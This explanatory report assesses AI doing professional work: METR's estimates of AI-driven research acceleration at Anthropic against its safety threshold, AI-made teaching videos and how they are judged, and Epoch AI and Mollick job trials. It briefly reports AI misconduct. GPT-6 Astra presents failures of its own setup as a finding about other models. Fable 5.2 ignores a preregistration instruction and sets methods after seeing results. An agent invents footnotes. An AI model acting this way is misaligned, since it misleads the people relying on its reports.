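AI research is itself a kind of computational science, and AI companies have measured how much their own models contribute to it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings may have the same biases as those of other automated judges.

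Staff surveys give even larger numbers. Employees at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered informal polls with little effort and one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticized the sample size, wording and coarse questions of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's risk report.

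Respondents to a METR survey (METR, 2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 30% gain a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier finding that developers can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmarks after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

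METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of an increase of 0.9 times the old pace comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

That is far below 12, but the two numbers don't necessarily conflict. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and does nothing for the other half, such as waiting for a large training run to finish. The whole process then speeds up by

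1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8.

An employee who thinks mainly of the half that AI speeds up could report a twelvefold gain in good faith. The self-reports could also be too high.

METR's estimate has serious weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so real research may have sped up less. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive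 and could help other developers go faster.

Outside evaluators usually see much less. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and had access to the model for ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

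The estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. The system card for Mythos 5.2 estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times and argued that using the model does not double the pace of research. thezvi objects that 32 of Anthropic's 100 recalculations of the estimate gave a value of 2 or more. A day after the model's release, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

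None of this shows that an AI system could hold a researcher's job. In the METR report, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. A doubling of the pace is also compatible with the results of Kirgis and colleagues' agents. If agents can do all the engineering while people choose the questions and notice the dead ends, research could go much faster even if the agents' own papers would fail review.

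### A convincing demonstration

The following specification is this report's own synthesis, not an established test. It combines the method of Kirgis and colleagues with safeguards against the problems of checking, credit and selection.

The questions should come from scientists in several fields who have collected data but not published any results. Before the agent starts, these scientists should register each question, anything they already know about it, and what would count as an adequate answer. For some questions, the data should be too poor to answer them, as may be the case for the river. The agent must be free to say so, unlike Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had to submit a paper.

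Testers should choose the fields carefully. Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic answers those requests with Claude Opus 5 instead. Anthropic also limited Fable 5.2's training in some kinds of AI research. A test in either field could therefore measure an older model or a deliberate restriction. Climate science, astronomy and economics would avoid this problem. Whatever the field, testers should record which model answered each request.

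The organizers should withhold part of every dataset from the agent. After exploring the rest, the agent should register its final analysis and the results it expects, and the organizers should then run that analysis on the withheld part. One of the graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study suspected that the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. Testing on withheld data would expose most findings that depend on such choices, but not a fault that affects the whole dataset, such as the moved sensor.

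Qualified scientists who are new to the project should work on the same questions as the agent, with the same data, computing budget and deadline. Four weeks would be a more realistic deadline than six days. The agent and the scientists should both be able to message the people who collected the data, and the organizers should log every reply to show who contributed what. Nobody should extend the deadline or request a clearer draft for only one side.

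The agent itself should choose the one report it submits for each question. The organizers should publish the result for every question, including runs that crashed or ended without a report. If the developer tried the questions privately beforehand, the test is void.

At least three specialists should review each report, because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The reviewers should not know who wrote each report. An editor should therefore put all reports into the same format and length, because writing style can reveal that an agent wrote the report. The scientists who supplied the question should grade the reports too. They can do so blind when human and AI reports are mixed, but could not when the agent's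 paper was the only one.

More questions would make the test's result more precise. With acceptance rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the agent and the scientists would be about 25 percentage points with 30 questions and about 14 with 100. At $3,000 per question, running the agent on 100 questions would cost $300,000, and paying the scientists would cost far more. As in the software trial, the organizers should set the pass mark beforehand.

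Finally, an independent team should try to replicate the accepted findings from the written reports, with new data wherever possible. It should try to replicate the human findings too, since some of those will also fail. Replication will be slow, especially for questions like the one about the river, where new data means waiting for another summer. Until the results arrive, a high acceptance rate shows that the agent can persuade specialists, but not that its findings are correct.

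## Educational content: making material that teaches

Makers of educational content plan and produce lessons, worksheets, videos and similar material. Experts can approve a lesson from which students learn nothing, just as reviewers can accept a finding that later fails to replicate.

Suppose a publisher wants a four-minute video on comparing fractions for nine-year-olds. Some children of that age think 1/8 is larger than 1/6, because 8 is larger than 6. The creator has to know this or find it out, because a lesson that only names the parts of a fraction wouldn't correct the mistake. The creator decides to show two identical bars, one cut into six pieces and one into eight, then writes the narration, animates the bars, checks the result and tries it on a few children. They now compare 1/6 and 1/8 correctly, but several also say that 1/6 is larger than 5/8, because they have wrongly concluded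 that a bigger bottom number always means a smaller fraction. The creator adds an example with different top numbers and tries the video again.

*CourseBlueprint* (2026), a paper on generating lecture videos, uses the term "pedagogical content knowledge" for much of this skill. It includes putting ideas in an order that learners can follow, choosing the right depth and vocabulary, and holding attention. Producing a single thirty-minute lecture can also take hours of planning, slide design, narration and editing. AI systems have so far automated production more than the work with learners that comes before and after it.

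### How an AI system makes a teaching video

*TheoremExplainAgent* (Ku, Chong and colleagues, 2025) generates videos that explain theorems, and *Code2Video* (Chen, Lin and Shou, 2025) generates short lectures on topics from 3Blue1Brown, a popular YouTube mathematics channel. Both systems write code for Manim, an animation library that originated with that channel. The code fixes the position of every formula and shape, so text stays sharp and anyone can edit the result. Google's Veo 3, which generates the picture directly, often produced blurry or corrupted text in Chen and colleagues' tests.

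The two systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A user supplies the goal, such as the name of a theorem and a short description. Code2Video also considers the likely audience.
2. A planning agent divides the topic into sections and puts them in order.
3. The planner turns each section into a storyboard, which pairs lines of text or narration with animations.
4. A coding agent writes the Manim program. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error and tries again. TheoremExplainAgent gives up after five attempts. Code2Video first repairs the faulty line, then the block around it, and rewrites the whole section only if both repairs fail.
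5. Manim renders the code as a video, and TheoremExplainAgent adds a synthetic voice.
6. In Code2Video, a critic model looks for overlapping objects, hidden text and large empty areas. Models are bad at saying how far to move a misplaced object, so Code2Video divides the screen into a six-by-six grid and the critic names a free cell.

Planning mattered most. When Chen and colleagues removed the planner, their main quiz score fell from 82 to 40.5, while removing the critic lowered it only to 60.7.

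Neither system includes a step where the learner responds. *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds one in a system called PIVOT, which plans around learning objectives and prior knowledge and follows each video with a quiz. In a lesson on bubble sort, a method of sorting numbers by repeatedly swapping neighbors, the quiz asks which number is certain to be in its final place after the first pass. A learner who picks the smallest gets a new video explaining why the answer is the largest. PIVOT is also designed to use quiz results to plan later lessons, much as the creator of the fractions video did. However, Ma and colleagues evaluated it with ratings from AI models and experienced instructors, not with learners' test scores.

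### Scores and typical faults

Ku and colleagues tested their system on 240 theorems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science, ranging from high school to graduate level. It completed 93.8% of the videos with OpenAI's o3-mini and 55% with GPT-4o. AI models graded the finished videos on five qualities, and 12 students graded a sample of 40. The AI models also graded ten human-made YouTube videos for comparison.

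| Quality | o3-mini's videos | Human-made videos | Correlation of AI and student grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and depth | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Visual relevance | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Logical flow | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Layout | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Visual consistency | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

The AI and human videos both score 0.77 overall, but they tie almost entirely because of logical flow, a category where the AI grades barely correlate with the students' grades. Without that category, the same formula (a geometric mean) gives about 0.75 for the AI videos and 0.80 for the human ones. The correlation is even lower for accuracy, so the AI accuracy grades are also weak evidence that the content is correct.

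Most failures happened because the model used Manim functions that don't exist. Most of the finished videos had small layout faults, such as overlapping text, and the chemistry videos drew flasks and atoms as crude shapes. One video explained chain codes, which record the outline of a shape as a series of directions, but put its arrows in the wrong places. Ku and colleagues point out that the picture revealed a misunderstanding that was hard to diagnose from the model's written answer. This helps researchers, but the incorrect diagram would have misled a student learning from the video.

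Chen and colleagues' benchmark covers 117 topics. Claude Opus 4.1's videos scored 87.9 out of 100 for appearance when it used the full Code2Video pipeline and 37.8 when it wrote the code directly. The original 3Blue1Brown videos scored 99.7.

All of these models are old, but some newer ones still often write animation code that doesn't run. Specialized training can prevent most of these failures. Liang and Liao (2026), in *ManimCode*, trained a small model on 24,034 animations and on records of how a larger model had corrected them. They then compared it with the same small model without this training in the two 2025 systems. Code2Video completed 107 of its 117 videos with the trained model and 19 without the training, while TheoremExplainAgent completed all 239 with it and 53 without. On separate tests with short animations, about 97% of the programs rendered, but an AI judge rated the results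 only 2.94 and 3.44 out of 5. In one case, the model moved a list away from a progress bar and pushed it off the bottom of the screen, then moved it back and covered the bar again.

The judge's ratings are also uncertain. One member of the team compared 98 pairs of videos without knowing which system had made each video. This person and the judge agreed 67% of the time when both had a preference, but only 29% of the time when the judge's two scores were close.

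In *ManimAgent*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave their system a memory of what had worked and failed in earlier animations. Human graders who didn't know which version they were seeing accepted 84.9% of its first attempts, up from 62.0% with an empty memory. A ready-made library of Manim code did almost as well, at 83.3%. Jiang and colleagues relied on human graders because an AI reviewer had selected the memories, so the system could have adapted to that reviewer's preferences.

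Some benchmarks assess more than appearance. *ManiBench* (2026), a 12-problem pilot, also measures how many expected teaching elements an animation includes. The best model rendered 66.7% of the problems, but coverage of the teaching elements averaged only 0.18. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) describes a benchmark that supplies a learner profile with each request, so it can penalize an otherwise good video that doesn't suit that learner. The Remote Labor Index includes animation projects, but its graders judge whether a client would accept them, not whether viewers learn anything.

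### Why a correct, attractive video can fail

A subject expert can check whether the material is correct, and a designer can check whether it is well produced. Neither check measures learning gain, the improvement in learners' test scores due to the material.

Derek Muller, a physics education researcher who later founded the YouTube channel Veritasium, demonstrated the difference with videos on Newton's laws. In *Saying the wrong thing* (2008), Muller, Bewes, Sharma and Reimann randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four versions. One was a concise explanation, and another added interesting extra information. The other two included common misconceptions, which the narrator stated and refuted in one and a student and a tutor discussed in the other. Students who saw the misconceptions gained about 0.8 standard deviations more on the test than those who saw the concise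 version.

According to Muller, students who think they already understand a topic don't notice when a clear explanation contradicts what they believe. A creator can avoid this by having a character in the fractions video argue that 1/8 is larger and then cut up the bars to check. An AI system given only the topic "comparing fractions" has to work out for itself that the video needs this scene.

Production quality can still help people learn. The psychologist Richard Mayer and his colleagues have run many experiments on how people learn from words and pictures. He argues that people can process only a limited amount through their eyes and ears at once, so material should not waste that capacity. His principles include putting labels next to the things they name, showing a picture while the narrator is talking about it, leaving out entertaining but irrelevant details, and not printing the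 whole narration on the screen. A program could detect some violations, such as a label placed far from its bar in a chart.

*PedaCo-Gen* (2026) applies Mayer's theory earlier, while the script is still easy to change. In its experiment, 23 education professionals revised AI-written scripts either with Mayer's guidelines as a reference or with an AI assistant, then rated the one-minute videos. Such guidelines make a good lesson more likely, but their effects vary; for example, a label that helps a beginner can distract someone who already knows the subject.

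Asking learners whether they liked the material can be misleading, because they may prefer material that teaches them less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty, Miller, Callaghan and Kestin (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to a polished lecture or to an active class on the same material, in which students first tried to solve the problems in small groups. The groups then swapped for a second topic. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active classes but felt that they had learned less. This is probably because struggling with a problem feels like failure, while a fluent lecture is easy to follow and creates a sense of understanding.

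Developers who train a video system on viewers' ratings could therefore make it worse at teaching. On his web page about the study *Students prefer personalized, AI-generated educational videos over non-personalized, human-recorded videos*, Patterson warns that preference is not the same as learning and that novelty may have inflated the result. He adds that the students only imagined the alternative, a personalized video with a human presenter.

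### When an AI model plays the learner

Testing real learners takes time, so Chen and colleagues created TeachQuiz, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of a student. Each topic has ten multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model can already answer many of the questions, so a prompt instructs it to treat the topic as forbidden knowledge and to answer "insufficient evidence" when a question requires that knowledge. The model takes the quiz once under these instructions and again with the video, using only what the video shows. The score is the difference between the two results in percentage points.

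With Claude Opus 4.1's videos, the model went from 5% to 91%, a score of 86. The 3Blue1Brown originals scored 97.1. The 5% starting point is a problem for reading these scores as learning gains. A person who knew nothing and guessed would get about 25% right. The model gets 5% because it is following an instruction not to answer, while its knowledge of the topic remains intact. Chen and colleagues call this step "unlearning", but only Google can modify the model, so they could not have removed anything from it.

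After watching the video, the model may still answer from its old knowledge and cite the video as evidence. Chen and colleagues tested this partly by showing it videos on unrelated topics, which raised its score by only 2–5 points. The video's content clearly matters, but a vague or confusing video on the right topic might still remind the model of what it knows. A stricter control would show the key terms and pictures in random order without an explanation. If the model still did well, TeachQuiz would not be measuring how well the video teaches.

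TeachQuiz can at least detect videos that are nearly useless. In Liang and Liao's tests, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system's average score rose from −2.6 before training to 27.2 after it. Part of the increase came from completing more videos, because they counted a missing video as no gain. Per completed video, the score rose from about −16 to 30. The negative scores mean that the model did worse with the untrained system's videos than without them.

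Chen and colleagues also tested 40 people in five groups, each with six middle-school students and two undergraduates. Each group watched one type of video on 20 topics and answered five questions per topic. The group with Code2Video's best videos scored 80.3, slightly ahead of the group with the 3Blue1Brown originals at 78.8. But the AI videos averaged two minutes and the originals 17. The originals ran to more than five and a half hours in total, and participants finished only 36% of them. The comparison therefore shows little about which explanations are better, but it reveals a weakness of the simulated student, which gave the originals the higher score because it does not get tired or bored.

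Other researchers try to simulate particular learners and their mistakes. *StudentSim* (2026) discusses the "competence paradox", in which a capable model told to play a student with partial knowledge uses its own reasoning instead. It cites studies in which simulated students differed from real ones in how many problems they solved and which mistakes they made. Instructors also found the simulated students too attentive and articulate. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models misjudge which questions people find difficult.

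A child who thinks 1/8 is larger than 1/6 will usually make the same mistake with slices of cake, and may go back to it the day after a lesson. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's errors may not be this stable, because nothing ties its answers to a fixed state of knowledge. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) therefore tests whether a simulated misconception survives a conversation. Almost any lesson will appear to work on a simulated child who gives up the mistake at the first hint.

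Simulated learners could still help a creator find a missing step or an ambiguous question before children see the material. Before using them for grading, researchers would have to show that their results rank lessons in the same order as real learners' results. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) recommends comparing simulated and real learners on the types of errors they make, how long their misconceptions last and how they recover. A system trained on simulated learners would still need a new check, because it could have learned to exploit the ways they differ from real ones.

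### Trials with real learners

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* arranges the evidence about AI tutors in five levels. The first and lowest is the quality of individual responses. The fourth is learning gains in people, and the fifth is transfer to new problems or retention after a delay. Few studies of AI-made videos provide evidence at the fifth level.

*Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos* (Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues, 2025) is one of the larger direct comparisons of the two. The researchers used AI tools to write, illustrate and present four short videos for a management course, and compared them with human-made videos on the same subjects. According to *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), the 447 participants did equally well on the test with either type, but found the human-made videos slightly more enjoyable. This is encouraging for AI-made material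 on basic concepts, but people operated the tools, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could do the job alone.

Some other studies mainly compare presenters. In *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors*, students performed equally well with an artificial and a human instructor, although they described the artificial one as distracting and uncomfortable. *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos* also found no detectable difference, but it had only 13 participants, and its two groups started at quite different levels, answering 14% and 38% of the questions correctly before the first video. Replacing the presenter leaves most of the creator's job untested, because somebody still has to decide what the presenter will say.

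A study compared teacher-made and AI-assisted videos on thyroid eye disease by testing medical residents after five minutes and again after one week. The two groups did not differ significantly at either time. Both had improved after five minutes, but neither had kept the improvement a week later, so their equal standing at one week reflects only the absence of a lasting effect from either video. A trial that tested residents only after five minutes would not have detected this loss.

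*Educational impact and cost efficiency of AI-enhanced videos in pediatric surgery training* reports that test scores were 5–9 percentage points higher with AI-enhanced videos across five topics, or about 0.7–0.8 standard deviations. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Viewers also rated the AI-enhanced videos as much more professional, so the higher scores may reflect better production, which a human designer could also have provided.

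*An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) describes Google's Learn Your Way, which converts a textbook chapter into text, slides, a video, an audio lesson and a mind map. The platform adapts them to the student's school grade and interests and adds quizzes. In a randomized trial, Google compared it with an ordinary digital reader, using one chapter on how the adolescent brain develops. Google reported that the 60 participants were 15 to 18 years old and had up to 40 minutes to study. The Learn Your Way group scored 9% higher on an immediate test. Three to five days later, it averaged 78% on a second test, compared with 67% for the other group.

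The delayed test is a strength, but the trial doesn't show that AI explained the chapter better. Learn Your Way included quizzes, and answering questions helps people remember material. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), the project's main report, acknowledges that it is unclear which component helped most. A fairer test would give the comparison group the same number of questions. It would also replace the plain digital reader with good interactive material made by a professional, since the current comparison shows only that Learn Your Way beats an unmodified textbook.

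Another randomized trial compared three ways of teaching the same two course modules: an AI teacher, a human teacher, and recorded lectures with a chatbot. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) reports an improvement with the AI teacher. That teacher both lectured and answered questions, so the trial can't show that the lecture material alone caused the improvement.

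A much larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026), involved 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and students learned more, as measured by supervised, in-person exams. This is strong evidence that teachers can use AI well, and it shows that a large trial with secure exams is possible. The trial didn't test whether an AI system could have designed the tools without the teachers.

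### How many learners a trial needs

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert the results to a common scale, the standardized effect size:

*d* = (*A* − *B*) / *S*,

where *A* is the average score with the AI material, *B* is the average with the human-made material and *S* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much learners' scores vary within a group. If the averages are 14 and 15 out of 20 and the standard deviation is 4, *d* is −0.25.

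When a small trial finds no significant difference, the two materials may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that AI material is good enough, researchers can run a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how much worse it may be and then test whether they can rule out anything beyond that margin. For a margin of 0.2, the number of learners in each group is

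*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392.

The 1.96 limits the risk of passing material that is actually 0.2 worse to 2.5%. With the 0.84, material as good as the professional's has an 80% chance of passing. With 392 learners in each group, the margin of error on *d* is about 0.14, so the AI material passes only if the measured effect is above −0.06.

The table shows roughly how precise the earlier trials were, assuming groups of equal size where the exact split is unknown.

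| Trial | Learners per group | 95% margin of error in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI avatar and human presenter | 6–7 | ±1.1 |
| Code2Video's human study | 8 | ±1.0 |
| Learn Your Way | About 30 | ±0.5 |
| AI-made and human-made management videos | About 224 | ±0.19 |
| Non-inferiority trial with a margin of 0.2 | 392 | ±0.14 |

Only the management trial comes close. With groups of that size, equally good material would have had about a 56% chance of passing.

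A margin of 0.2 may also be too generous. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, calls an effect of 0.2 large for school programs measured by broad achievement tests. The average learner with material that is 0.2 worse would score at about the 42nd percentile of the comparison group. If the professional's lesson raises scores by only 0.3 compared with no lesson, a version that is 0.2 worse loses two-thirds of the benefit. Halving the margin to 0.1 would require four times as many learners, or nearly 1,570 per group.

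The number of learners required also depends on the trial's design. A pretest that correlates 0.6 with the final test reduces the number to about 250 per group, because researchers can adjust for what learners already knew. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals increases it, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar scores. For classes of 25, if 10% of the variation in scores is between classes, the trial needs 3.4 times as many learners. Assigning individuals is easier with a video than with a teacher, because pupils in the same room can watch different versions with headphones.

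### A convincing demonstration

The design below is this report's own synthesis, not an established test. The agent does a content creator's whole job, from the brief to revision, and the result is compared with good professional work.

The organizers should commission a series of five lessons in each of three subjects, such as fractions for nine-year-olds, electric circuits for teenagers and judging historical sources for adults. A system that only makes good mathematical animations would struggle with the history lessons. Each brief should state the audience, the learning goal and the maximum length, but not list learners' likely misconceptions. The agent should be able to question teachers and a few learners, and it should choose the format. Experienced professionals should receive the same brief, deadline and access to learners. Independent teachers should confirm that the professionals'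 lessons are good enough to use in class.

People who have not seen either series should write the tests, based only on the learning goals. Neither the agent nor the professionals should see the questions, because they could then write lessons that rehearse the answers. Some questions should resemble the lesson, and others should require learners to apply the idea to a new situation. After a lesson that shows fractions as bars, for example, a child might be asked whether a cyclist who has ridden 5/8 of a route has gone farther than one who has ridden 1/6 of it. Before any learner sees either series, subject experts should check both for errors without knowing who made which.

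The first versions of the lessons should go to about 100 learners per subject. The agent and the professionals should then see the learners' answers and comments, and the points where they stopped watching, and revise their own lessons once. Everyone in the main trial should be new to the material. A separate group should get the agent's first version, to test whether its revisions helped. With about 392 learners for each version, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations.

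In the main trial, the organizers should randomly assign individuals to the AI series or the professional series, without revealing which is which until the end. A smaller group should take the tests before receiving any lesson. Without this group, two useless series would look equally good, as the thyroid videos did after a week. Participants should take supervised tests immediately after the series and again four weeks later, and the later result should determine whether the agent passes.

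The agent should have to pass in all three subjects, because an average could hide a failure in one. This requires a larger trial. If the test in each subject has an 80% chance of passing material that is truly equal, the agent will pass all three only about 51% of the time. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes about 590 learners per group. If a fifth of them miss the delayed test, the trial would have to start with about 730 per group, or roughly 4,400 in total for the main comparison. That is fewer than the 7,200 in the university trial, although supervising nine-year-olds would add difficulties.

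The main analysis should include everyone who takes the delayed test, even those who stopped watching, because failing to keep learners watching is a flaw in the lessons. But learners who barely watch will score similarly whichever series they were given, which makes it easier for poor AI material to pass. The organizers should therefore repeat the analysis with only the learners who completed most of the lessons, and require the AI material to pass both analyses. They should report learners' enjoyment separately.

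An independent team should run the trial and record any human help the agent receives, such as a person rejecting a bad draft. Media and Learning's *Do AI avatars teach as well as humans* describes a memory experiment with about 500 people that researchers ran in cooperation with Synthesia, a company that sells AI video software. Such cooperation can be useful, but the supplier should not choose the comparison material or the questions. The team should publish both series and all the results, and release the tests once nobody needs them for further trials. Other teachers could then check whether the professional lessons were strong competition.

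## What success in all three jobs would show

A single agent that passed the trials for all three jobs would have worked as an engineer for three months, answered research questions as well as qualified scientists, and made lessons as effective as a professional's. Someone who accepts the argument for job tests would call that agent generally intelligent. No agent has taken these trials, but several people have given current models an employer's work and drawn conclusions about AGI from the results.

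### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The Epoch Automation Reports, in which Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff's work, come closest to an employer's test. They grew out of a smaller experiment in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his job and spent 30–60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it.

| Task | What happened in February 2026 | When Ho expected a 50% chance of success |
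| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the website of a complex economic model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | After about forty comments, Ho still preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

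The copying is dull and takes Ho about two hours. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over a button that would have sent the garbled version to more than 10,000 subscribers.

Hong and colleagues expanded the experiment in October with newer models. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

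The rubrics list what Epoch AI would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to an AI model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it.

The best models did well at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear. In research design, they could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In graphic design, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a staff designer made a simple one. Open-weight models,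 whose developers publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, had trouble even with the clear tasks.

A model that meets 65% of rubric items may still almost never complete a whole task. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items, and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per item, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 90% it would do so 12% of the time, and at 97% about 54% of the time. Real items are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model could improve for a long time while finishing almost no tasks, then quite suddenly start to finish many.

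That has already happened with a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues dropped because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping each task once a model can do it makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but the test will then understate how much of the job AI can do. Adding one task with a score of 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to 68%.

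In November, Hong tested another six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. None met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1 in October. This large gain on benchmarks was not enough to pass, although a pass-or-fail verdict can't show how much closer Fable 5.2 came.

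The test is small, and Epoch AI's staff both chose the tasks and set the standard. It is also harsher than a real job in one respect, because a new employee can ask a colleague what a good chart looks like. Ho says he normally gets many helpful comments on his drafts.

### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave a more favorable verdict in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026. He defines AGI as an AI that is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He points out that this definition excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. After trying Fable 5.2 before its release, he called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it performs at an expert's level in much of its work but falls well below human ability in important parts of many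 tasks.

Three of his trials happen to resemble the three jobs. For software, he asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model studied the software written for the keyboard, worked out how to control the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick, and then wrote six games, which worked the first time. It was impressive at making sense of unfamiliar code, but the trial produced code that nobody will have to maintain.

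For research, the model had to find an open question about entrepreneurship and write a paper. It estimated that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student, and he had spent less than an hour on it.

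But he had also asked the model to preregister its methods, which means publishing them before the analysis. The model instead kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism from its reviewing agents with a new analysis and never cut anything. Nobody has fully checked the findings.

The educational trial was to make a fun version of a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. However, the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model's explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice also did not take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes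 but detected none of them without help. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

These trials are weaker evidence than Epoch AI's, because one person chose the tasks, judged the work and knew that an AI had made it. No learners took the course. But the trials are a useful complement, because the same model did all three kinds of work and Mollick describes the faults in detail.

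### The argument over AGI

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said so when GPT-6 Astra came out. The newsletter had early access to the model, used more than 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on practical tasks, and concluded that Astra belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

The case for AGI depends mostly on breadth. Nobody built Fable 5.2 to study filing fees or annotate poems. Its robotics results are better evidence of generality than another high score in coding would be. Anthropic says it can control robots in tasks for which it had no explicit training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, ahead of most AI systems built for the purpose. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%.

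People who make this case can also point out that humans need supervision. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 in a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before the launch, partly because the model had assumed it could easily create infrastructure that did not exist yet. He doubts it could run the business alone, but he would also have had questions for a person who made the same promise.

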